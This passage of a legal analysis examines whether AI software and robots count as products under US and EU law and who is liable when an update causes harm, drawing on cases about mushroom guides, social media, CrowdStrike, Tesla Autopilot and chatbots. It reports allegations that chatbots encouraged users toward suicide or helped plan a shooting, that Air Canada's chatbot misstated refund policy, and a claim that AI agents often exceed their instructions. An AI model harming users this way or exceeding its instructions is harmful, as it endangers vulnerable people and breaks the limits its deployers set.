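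In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the publisher, reasoning that the book's paper and binding were a product but the information in it was not.

The *Winter* court had to distinguish earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products. In one, a chart left out the highest ground near an airport and an aircraft crashed. The court compared such a chart to a compass, a technical tool that a pilot uses directly, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might be like a chart. Lawyers often quote this remark, but it does not bind later courts because the case did not involve software.

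In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), an appeals court held that the Public Safety Assessment, a computer-based risk model developed by a charitable foundation, was not a product under New Jersey law. New Jersey judges used the model to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. June Rodgers sued after a man who had been released days earlier allegedly murdered her son. The court reasoned that the foundation had not distributed the model commercially and had supplied information and recommendations rather than anything like tangible property.

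A navigation model differs from the software in *Rodgers* because the robot follows its output without a person deciding whether it should. If the model calculates a turn that is too tight, the robot makes that turn. *Rodgers* would be more useful to a vendor whose software only advised a nurse which corridor was clear.

A single program can also both provide information and perform a function. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a woman went blind after taking a drug whose pharmacy leaflet omitted a serious warning. PDX, the software company, had changed its program so that pharmacies could print a shorter leaflet. PDX argued that information is not a product, but the patient's complaint was about the program that had cut the text. A California appeals court let the claim continue without deciding whether it would succeed.

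### Apps and social media

In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit the claimant, who alleged that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court ruled that the app was a product because the claim arose from its design rather than from ideas expressed in it. The result seems sensible, but the court relied partly on the rule that a tangible medium carrying information is a product, and an app is not obviously a tangible medium.

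Courts hearing social media addiction cases have given two conflicting answers. In federal court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in November 2023 to classify whole platforms as either products or services. She examined each alleged defect separately, an approach Trial Magazine describes as fact-specific. Claims about weak parental controls, for example, could proceed as product claims because the defect resembled a missing child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle, but claims about ideas or content could not.

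A month earlier, Kuhl had rejected all the product claims in the parallel California cases. Kuhl reasoned that the platforms were intangible and had a direct relationship with their users. They also had no single expected function, since a grandmother may want family photographs while a business wants customers, and each user's experience changed as the algorithm responded to them. Applying product law, Kuhl wrote, would be "like trying to fit a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". Kuhl allowed negligence claims to continue because they focused on the companies' conduct.

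The claimants still had a remedy. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. But that case relied on years of evidence about what the companies knew. A visitor with a $31,500 claim could rarely afford to collect as much evidence about a robot vendor.

Most of Kuhl's reasons would help the visitor. A robot is tangible, and people broadly agree that it should carry medication without hitting anyone. The visitor also has no relationship with the vendor, which is the problem strict liability was meant to solve. The vendor could correctly argue that a robot with a new model every month isn't a static product, but all robots with the same release share its faults, just as all pilots with the same chart are exposed to the same errors.

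The feature-by-feature approach also has limits. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), which Benesch summarises, users complained that TikTok had left harmful videos online after they reported them. The court rejected the product claim because the users objected to TikTok's decisions, not to how the reporting tool worked. By the same reasoning, a robot's inability to detect a child would support a product claim, but a vendor's decision to ignore a hospital's complaint about the robot might support only a negligence claim.

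### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

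In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the product claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The conversations that may have caused the harm were possible, according to Garcia, only because of the app's design.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents the decision as extending the social media reasoning to AI systems. But the ruling came early in the case, when Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026 (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026). As a result, no jury or appeals court tested the classification.

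In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects to separating an app's defects from what it expresses, mainly because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing the expression. He would limit product liability to physical goods. His objection has some force for a chatbot, whose human mannerisms are both a design choice and a way of speaking, but little for a robot, since a tight turn expresses nothing.

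Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model, helped to integrate it and supplied computing services that the app depended on. It would not have been enough for the app merely to use technology that Google had published. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make model developers strictly liable for other companies' apps, and so discourage them from letting others build on their models.

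That is a real drawback, but victims may need a second company to sue. Character.AI itself went bankrupt in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). If a small robot vendor also went bankrupt, a visitor could use Conway's reasoning against a larger company that supplied the language model and helped fit it into the robot. A company that only rented out ordinary computing power would have a better defence.

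### ChatGPT in court in 2026

Claimants are now making similar arguments about ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT is a defective product because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) describes the first steps towards coordinating several such suits in California. Kuhl's ruling does not bind the judges in those cases, but OpenAI could make the same point about expectations, since people use ChatGPT for everything from recipes to legal advice.

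In Florida, Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. Rinkerman notes that Joshi's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a product. That is weak evidence, since Kuhl rejected the same argument about social media companies on the ground that a company's choice of word does not determine the legal category. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

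A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 allowed a different suit to continue. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg found the family's suit in state court was not enough reason to dismiss a claim by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg. The ruling is a procedural win for the family and is not authority that a chatbot is a product.

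### European decisions before the new Directive

Older European decisions will matter for years because the 1985 rules still govern robots already on the market. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

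In *Krone*, the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper that printed bad advice about horseradish was not a defective product. The 1985 Directive covered physical movables and electricity but not services, and the advice was unrelated to the paper it was printed on. A vendor could argue that an update is also only information. However, the horseradish advice could hurt only a reader who chose to follow it, whereas a robot's navigation model controls the machine directly. The court did not decide whether such software is part of the machine.

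*Software Incubator* (C-410/19, 2021) helps claimants a little more. A sales agent had promoted a program for deploying and upgrading other software. When the software company ended the arrangement, the agent sought compensation under an EU law that protected only agents who sold goods. Customers had downloaded the program and paid for a perpetual licence. The Court held that this could be a sale of goods, because goods need not be tangible and a perpetual licence gives the customer something close to ownership.

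The court was interpreting the law on commercial agents, not product liability, so the case shows only that European judges don't always require goods to be tangible. Its reasoning also fits a purchase better than a subscription, because a hospital that loses the navigation software when it stops paying has not received a perpetual licence.

### Contracts that mix goods and services

American courts usually classify a contract that covers both goods and services by its predominant purpose. In *Bonebrake v. Cox* (1974), a federal appeals court contrasted hiring an artist to paint a portrait, which is mainly a service, with buying a water heater and having it installed, which is mainly a sale. Judges consider the wording of the contract, how much of the price is for each part, and what the customer mainly wanted.

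In *RRX*, the vendor supplied training, repairs and upgrades with the software. The court treated these services as incidental to the sale, so it applied Article 2 to the whole contract. Courts may find it harder to call upgrades incidental now that some vendors earn more from them than from selling the machine.

Under the traditional test, if services predominated, many courts did not apply Article 2 to any of the contract, so the buyer could lose the implied warranties even on the physical machine. The 2022 amendments to the UCC, which many states have adopted, change this for a "hybrid transaction", a single deal that combines a sale of goods with services, a lease of other goods, or a licence or sale of something that isn't goods.

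- If the goods predominate, Article 2 applies to the transaction, but a court can still apply other law to the parts that do not concern goods.
- If the goods do not predominate, the Article 2 rules about the goods themselves still apply to them. The rules about the transaction as a whole do not.

The amendments protect a hospital whose robot has a faulty motor, whichever part of the contract is bigger, but they don't specify whether the software counts as goods.

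### A robot sold with a software subscription

Suppose the hospital buys a robot for $40,000 and pays $1,000 a month for navigation software. Over five years the subscription costs $60,000, or 60 per cent of the total. The vendor would cite that figure as evidence that the contract is mainly for services. The hospital would answer that it wanted a working robot and had no use for the software without one.

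The hospital has the better argument if the robot can't move without the subscription. If the subscription only adds a dashboard of delivery statistics, it looks more like a separate service, but a fault in it is unlikely to hurt anyone. In states that have adopted the 2022 amendments, the robot would come with implied warranties either way, unless the vendor had disclaimed them.

The visitor's claim depends less on how the vendor charges for the software. Section 20 of the Restatement extends product liability to a company that supplies products and services together, if either the whole transaction or its product component counts as a sale or other distribution of a product. The vendor sold the robot commercially, so it can't avoid strict liability for the robot by charging separately for the software that steers it.

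### A rented robot

A rented robot can still be a product, even though the hospital doesn't own it. Section 20 also covers companies that lease products commercially. In *Samuel Friedland Family Enterprises v. Amoroso* (1994), Florida's Supreme Court applied strict liability to the rental of a sailboat that injured a hotel guest. Article 2A of the UCC, which governs leases, gives the hospital implied warranties similar to those for a sale.

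If the vendor's staff run the robots and the vendor charges for each delivery, it could argue that it is a courier using its own equipment and never sold or leased a robot to anyone.

| Arrangement | Visitor's strict liability claim against the vendor | Hospital's implied warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital buys the robot and subscribes to its software | Probably available | Yes for the robot, uncertain for later software |
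| Hospital rents the robot and directs it | Probably available | Yes, under the rules on leases |
| Vendor runs the robot and charges per delivery | Doubtful | Probably none |

The result in the last row is strange because the visitor may have to prove negligence even though the vendor has the most control. The vendor trains the model, sends the updates and supervises the robot. A court could avoid this result by focusing on the robot's mass production instead of the contract, or by extending strict liability as Florida did for rentals. The vendor's control would at least make negligence easier to argue, since the vendor could not blame the hospital's staff for how the robot was driven.

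If the vendor owns the robot and rents it to the hospital, the vendor bears the $40,000 of damage to it unless the contract provides otherwise. The hospital's loss then drops from $73,000 to $33,000.

### What an update is

The visitor could argue that each update is a new product. The vendor gives each release its own version number, tests it separately and sends identical copies to every customer, much as a publisher issues a new edition of a chart. The release can be defective even if the robot was safe when sold, and the vendor supplies it commercially, through a subscription.

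The hospital might also want the navigation model to count as goods with their own delivery date. Under Article 2, a breach of an implied warranty normally occurs when the seller delivers the goods, and the buyer has four years from then to sue. If the vendor delivered a sound robot in January 2027 and a faulty model in March 2029, it breached no implied warranty by delivering the robot, so the hospital's claim would have to rest on the delivery of the model. But a navigation model is useless without a robot, and if every update counted as separate goods, a vendor that sends a small correction every week would be delivering 52 products a year.

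It is more natural to treat the update as a change to the old product. A robot hit the visitor, and ordinary people would judge the safety of the whole machine rather than the software file alone. This view also avoids the argument about whether software is tangible, and it is close to the new EU Directive's approach. In America, however, the visitor could still lose under the factory-gate principle, even if the court agrees that the case concerns a product.

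The vendor would prefer to call the update a service. The hospital pays it every month to maintain the robot, and the law has traditionally treated repair as a service. A mechanic who carelessly adjusts a car's brakes is liable for negligence but has not sold a new car. In a negligence case, the court would also examine what the vendor knew from its tests and incident reports, which is often what the complaint is about. But a vendor can put the same mistake into a thousand robots overnight, while a mechanic works on one car at a time. The visitor also cannot see the vendor's tests.

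*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors where nobody can separate the human and AI contributions to a harm. Under such schemes, it would matter less whether software is a product or a service. The case for them is weaker for a robot whose logs record which version was running, because a court can often trace the robot's error to the update.

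For the visitor's injury, it seems best to treat the whole updated robot as the product, provided the court also judges its safety after the update. The law of services better fits a dispute over the vendor's slow response to the hospital's complaints. A court could apply product law to one claim and services law to the other, even though both involve the same robot, because the visitor's claim concerns a dangerous machine and the hospital's concerns what the vendor promised to do for its monthly fee.

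## Court decisions on harm after an update or a failure to update

Even if a court accepts that a robot is a product, the claimant must show what the vendor did wrong. Suppose again that the corridor accident happens in an American hospital. After a bad update, the visitor could argue that the updated robot was defective or that the vendor released the new model carelessly. If the vendor sent no update, the visitor could argue that it should have warned the hospital or repaired the robot. Because the hospital owns the robot, it could also sue over an update it never agreed to.

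### Faulty and careless updates

To prove a design defect under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the visitor normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes this risk-utility test as more like negligence than strict liability. Claimants often have to pay an expert to work out the alternative design, but after a faulty update the visitor can point to the previous model, which the robot was running the day before.

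The vendor might answer that the old model was worse overall. If the new one halves collisions with beds but causes a few more at corners, a court could find the design reasonable even though it injured this visitor.

A negligence claim concerns the vendor's conduct, such as whether it simulated a hospital corner before the release or tried the new model on a few robots first. The factory-gate principle is less of an obstacle here because the visitor is complaining about something the vendor did last week, so it matters little that the robot was safe when sold.

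### Warnings and recalls

A vendor that does nothing after the sale can also be liable. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller must warn people about a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller is aware of a substantial danger from the product, or should know about it.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
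- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A toaster manufacturer often fails to meet the second and third conditions because it doesn't know who owns its toasters. A robot vendor has an account for every hospital and can put a message on every robot's screen. The vendor can't warn each visitor, but the hospital can act on a warning for them by closing a corridor to robots.

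Long before the Restatement, some courts imposed a duty to warn owners about defects discovered after a sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors had learned that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told its dealers how to repair them but did not tell the owners. One of the cars seriously injured a mechanic, and Michigan's Supreme Court held that the company should have warned owners once it knew of the defect.

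The duty to recall or repair is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government specifically ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995), a case about an industrial press, Michigan's Supreme Court refused to create a general duty to recall or repair, partly because it thought legislatures and agencies were better placed to weigh the costs.

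The results can be odd for connected robots. Suppose the vendor discovers the cornering fault and emails every hospital about it, but doesn't send a correction that would take an afternoon to write. It has arguably met its duties under both sections. The visitor could still claim that the robot was defective when sold, but not if the danger arose later. Under the EU Directive, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later if the missing update was necessary for safety.

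A vendor that starts sending a fix has to finish sending it. If the update reaches 190 of 200 hospitals and nobody checks on the other ten, section 11 could apply. In an older example, *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979), a helicopter crashed when a tail rotor blade failed, years after Bell had developed a better one. A Texas appeals court held that Bell had taken on improving the blade's safety, and should have used its influence over its service stations to get the old blades replaced.

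### Whether closer contact widens a vendor's duties

In *Proximity-Driven Liability*, Smith (2014) argues that the law could expect more of sellers as they gain more information about, access to and control over products in use. This would not require a new legal rule. A vendor that receives near-miss reports "should know" more, one that can message every owner can easily warn them, and one that can change the software remotely can no longer claim that repair is impractical.

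Smith applies this to implied warranties, design defects and failures to warn or update. He also considers "negligent enabling" of someone else's wrongdoing. For example, a vendor might see from its data that a hospital's porters keep switching off a robot's obstacle sensor and do nothing.

Crootof (2019), in *The Internet of Torts*, focuses more on vendors that use their control against the owner. In *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, Crootof describes car companies that remotely disable a leased car days after one missed payment, when they once would have waited for two or three missed payments. If the driver then can't get a sick child to hospital, the company can say that the contract allowed it to disable the car. In *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, Crootof proposes new product liability rules and fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like those a lawyer owes a client.

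One objection to Smith is that if knowledge creates duties, a vendor may prefer not to know. It could stop collecting near-miss reports or sell robots that never connect to it. Smith considers the opposite reaction, that uncertainty about liability leads companies to monitor and control their products more closely. That seems more likely for robot vendors, since they need the data to train their models, but it also has a drawback, because cameras in hospital corridors record patients too.

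Wider duties might also have no end date. A vendor can correct last year's model at little cost, but it may no longer have the hardware needed to test a twelve-year-old one.

A lender could respond to Crootof that remote disabling lets it offer cars to people it would otherwise turn away. A duty of loyalty is also hard to apply when the vendor affects several people with different interests, such as a hospital that may want faster deliveries and a visitor who may want slower robots. A specific rule, such as a notice period before anyone disables a car, might solve the problem with less uncertainty.

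### *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

The largest American dispute over a pushed update concerns financial loss rather than injury. It involves Falcon, a CrowdStrike security program that runs deep inside Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a configuration update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, reset 40,000 servers by hand and put its losses at over $500 million, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025).

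Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024. It later withdrew its product liability and unfair business practices claims. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let two of the main remaining claims continue:

- **Gross negligence.** In Georgia this means failing to take even slight care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike skipped basic testing and sent the update to everyone at once instead of in stages.
- **Computer trespass.** Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed its computers anyway. CrowdStrike replies that the subscription contract authorised the updates, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*.

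Transportation Today reports that Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike was dismissed, but Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower version survived. Reuters is probably right, since the judge rejected the part of the claim based on statements made before the contract of 30 June 2022 and called the rest "more limited".

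The judge had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, and Georgia's standard for dismissing a case early is especially favorable to claimants. The ruling therefore does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or lacked permission.

The trespass claim is unusual because CrowdStrike was a supplier with legitimate access. Malone, in *The Use of Physical Analogy in Georgia’s Computer Trespass Statute*, considers comparisons with physical trespass essential to interpreting the statute. On that approach, CrowdStrike resembles a cleaner who has a key to the building and enters an office the owner had asked to keep closed. But the statute also requires intent, such as an intent to alter the computer or make it malfunction. CrowdStrike intended to alter Delta's computers but not to crash them, so the outcome may depend on whether an intent to alter is enough.

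The economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for financial losses from a failed contract, matters more than what each claim is called. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's arguments against applying the rule, noting that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. A tort claim can survive if it rests on a duty that exists without the contract, and Delta's trespass claim fits this exception well because it rests on the duty not to enter someone's computer without permission.

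CrowdStrike's contract with Delta caps its liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any recovery to be in the "single-digit millions". Even $9 million would be less than 2 per cent of what Delta says it lost. Georgia courts generally don't let a company use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, so Delta probably needs to prove more than an ordinary mistake to recover most of its loss.

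A claimant usually can't recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided, so Delta's own conduct could also reduce the amount. Delta took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slower recovery on Delta's old computer systems and its refusal of help. If the $500 million in losses had accumulated evenly over the five days, the last two would account for $200 million.

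According to *Commitments and Contingencies* in CrowdStrike's March 2026 annual report, the two sides were still exchanging evidence. The incident and related matters cost the company about $178 million after insurance over two financial years. ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike has also sued Delta in federal court, asking for a ruling that it owes only what the contract provides.

### Passengers and other airlines

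Airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no liability cap applied. They sued the company for negligence and public nuisance over missed work, missed medication and other consequences of flight delays. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed the case because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides such claims.

According to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, Judge Robert Pitman reasoned that if security vendors were liable for flight disruption, they would change their services for airlines and probably charge them more. In his view, this would affect the airlines much as federal regulation does. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, affirmed the dismissal on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons.

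The reasoning is specific to airlines, so it wouldn't protect a robot vendor from a claim by the hospital's visitor. But it left the passengers to claim from Delta, the deployer. Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, reports that a judge allowed some of those claims in January.

Insurance may cover part of a deployer's loss, but insurers can dispute the claim. United's cyber insurer refuses to pay for the CrowdStrike outage, saying third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

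### Updates that slowed iPhones

Apple's customers made a similar complaint about interference, although most of them had installed the updates themselves. In 2017 Apple released software that slowed some iPhones with worn batteries. Apple said this prevented unexpected shutdowns. Owners learned the reason only at the end of the year, after independent tests had shown the slowdown. By then, some had bought a new phone when a new battery would have been enough.

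In the federal case, *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation*, the owners claimed that Apple had trespassed on their phones and violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, by damaging the phones without authorisation. Apple argued that anyone who installs an update has agreed to it. The owners replied that they couldn't agree to a slowdown that Apple had not told them about. Judge Edward Davila let the computer intrusion claims continue, but the parties settled before trial.

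Apple agreed in 2020 to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. An appeals court set aside the settlement's approval in 2022 because the trial judge had applied the wrong legal standard. The judge approved it again in 2023, and owners received about $92 per claim in early 2024.

The consent argument could help the hospital, because clicking "install" on an update that the vendor describes as "stability improvements" hardly means agreeing to robots that pass closer to people. But the vendor would have a good answer if its release notes mentioned the change and nobody at the hospital read them.

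A car owner made a similar claim in *Bowen v. Porsche Cars North America*, which Seyfarth describes as apparently the first decision to consider the anti-hacking law for computers built into vehicles. The owner alleged that a satellite radio signal sent for a 2020 holiday promotion had damaged the car's communications unit and drained its battery. He had not installed anything, so his argument that he had not consented was simpler than the iPhone owners'.

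### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

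In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing led drivers to trust the system too much. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

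Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was therefore $42.6 million. McGee, who had settled with the claimants separately, was responsible for the other $86 million or so. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the claimants could not collect McGee's share from Tesla. Under the EU Directive, a driver's carelessness would not reduce what a manufacturer owed to a bystander, so Tesla would have been liable for the whole amount.

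Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

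Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault. But a company can behave very badly and still cause less than half of an accident, so this argument isn't decisive. The better argument concerns the amount. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced award would be about $128 million if calculated from Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million would be more than the punitive damages the jury awarded, so the choice of base is worth about $72 million to Tesla.

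The case is about how Tesla designed and described Autopilot, so it does not establish a duty to update cars already sold. But it suggests how a jury might react to a vendor that could have changed its software to limit where the system worked.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In an amended complaint, they allege that the company changed how the model should respond to users in danger.

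According to the complaint, OpenAI's earlier guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. The parents allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed the model to stay in the conversation instead, and that in February 2025 the company removed suicide from the list of forbidden topics and instructed the model only to take care. They also allege that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to about 300. OpenAI denies liability. It says that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

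If the parents can prove these changes, they have a comparison like the one between the robot's old and new models. Proving causation would be harder, because Adam's condition might have been getting worse for other reasons. There might also be a good reason for the new guidelines, since a model that ends the conversation could leave a suicidal person alone.

Adam used OpenAI's system directly, without a deployer, and could not have postponed the new guidelines or kept the old ones. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against the company and paused them until a trial judge was assigned.

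### When the deployer is careless

A deployer can't usually avoid a claim by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but according to a page it linked to, the airline gave no such refunds after travel.

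Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned information on the airline's own website, so it gives little guidance on how carefully a hospital must examine a model whose inner workings it can't inspect.

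Whether the hospital was negligent depends on what precautions were reasonable. Suppose it could spend $200 to try each new model on one supervised robot for an evening. If the trial lowered the chance of the visitor's $31,500 accident by one percentage point, it would save an expected $315, and skipping it would look careless. With a reduction of only half a point, the expected saving would be $157.50, less than the trial's cost, and relying on the vendor's tests would be easier to defend.

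The hospital could not avoid liability just by showing that other hospitals also install updates without testing them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about, even though few tugs carried reliable radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

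Testing also takes time, during which the robots keep running the old software. Delaying a new navigation model for a week makes sense, but delaying a security fix that long could be careless if attackers are already using the flaw. A hospital that can't install the two separately has a harder decision, and a mistake is easier to excuse.

In variant B, the visitor's claim against the hospital is strongest if the vendor's message described the danger. A hospital that read "robots may cut corners near pedestrians" and postponed the update for a month would have to explain why it didn't at least keep the robots out of busy corridors.

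The hospital's legal position also weakens with each incident. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that deployers must now foresee that AI agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, because so many have done so in public. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require the deployer to have predicted exactly how it would happen. The argument may be too broad for a robot with a good record. But once nurses have reported two near misses at the same corner, the hospital would struggle to argue that a third was unforeseeable, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the model.

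### Later fixes as evidence

Suppose the vendor corrects the robot's cornering two days after it hits the visitor. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents the visitor from telling the jury about the correction. If a measure taken after an injury would have made the injury less likely, the claimant can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule's main purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs.

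The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. In variant B, the vendor sent the safety update before the collision, so the visitor could show it to the jury. A court can still admit a later fix for another purpose, such as proving that the vendor controlled the robot or that a safer design was feasible, if the vendor disputes either point. For example, if the vendor claims it had no way to change the hospital's robots, the visitor could show that the vendor changed all of them two days after the collision.

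The rule doesn't protect everything a company says or writes after an accident. Many courts admit reports from internal investigations, because a report on what went wrong is not a repair. Apologies are not repairs either. In its complaint, Delta Air Lines (2024) quotes CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, as telling a hacking conference that the company had done things "horribly wrong". Judge Ellerbe cited the remark when she let the gross negligence claim continue.

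California, where many software companies are based, has a weaker rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), its Supreme Court let claimants in a strict liability case show that the manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after the accident. The court thought that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just because the fix could be used as evidence against it.

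That reasoning is convincing for a dangerous fault in thousands of robots, but less convincing for the small improvements that vendors send every week, most of which prevent no lawsuits. The EU Directive's rule is in between, since a court may consider the later update but can't find a defect based on that update alone.

### Proving which version was running

Inspecting the robot may not reveal which version it was running, because it may have erased the old model when it installed another update the same night.

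In American federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and the lost records can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm. But the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to keep them from the other side. An automatic overnight update probably doesn't show that intent. The hospital would still be wise to disconnect the robot after a collision and copy its software before allowing any update.

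Claimants can also be unable to get records that exist. In *Benavides*, Tesla said for years that it could not find key data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. A forensic expert working for the claimants eventually recovered the data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent it to Tesla. Those claimants had tens of millions of dollars at stake, far more than the visitor's $31,500.

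If no record survives of which model the robot was running, the visitor may have to rely on probabilities. Suppose that in every 100,000 deliveries the old model hits someone once and the new model four times, and that half the robots had the new model on the day of the accident. The chance that the robot in the collision had the new model is 4 in 5, which is above the 50 per cent that a civil claimant normally needs. If the vendor had installed the new model on only a tenth of the robots, the chance would be 4 in 13, or about 31 per cent.

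A careful staged rollout could make it harder for the first person injured by the new model to prove a claim. Courts are also reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone, and usually only the vendor has them.

A user of a cloud service such as ChatGPT can save the conversation but may have no machine to examine, because the model, its instructions and any safety filters are on the vendor's computers. The vendor may also have been testing two versions on different users at the same time. Even if it kept every version, rerunning the old one may not reproduce the same answer, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. If the court orders the vendor to allow the test, running each version thousands of times could still show how often it gives a dangerous answer.

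## What contracts between vendors and deployers say about updates

Whether the hospital can recover its €73,000 loss depends mostly on its contract with the vendor. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover that loss, and American courts usually reject tort claims for a damaged product and the income lost as a result. The contract may also determine whether the hospital could have refused the update.

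Published terms show what vendors offer customers who can't negotiate. Four sets of terms cover most of the relevant clauses:

- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for firms that build on its AI models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, gives 17 June 2025 as the effective date.
- OpenAI's Services Agreement, also for business customers, in the version of 31 May 2025.
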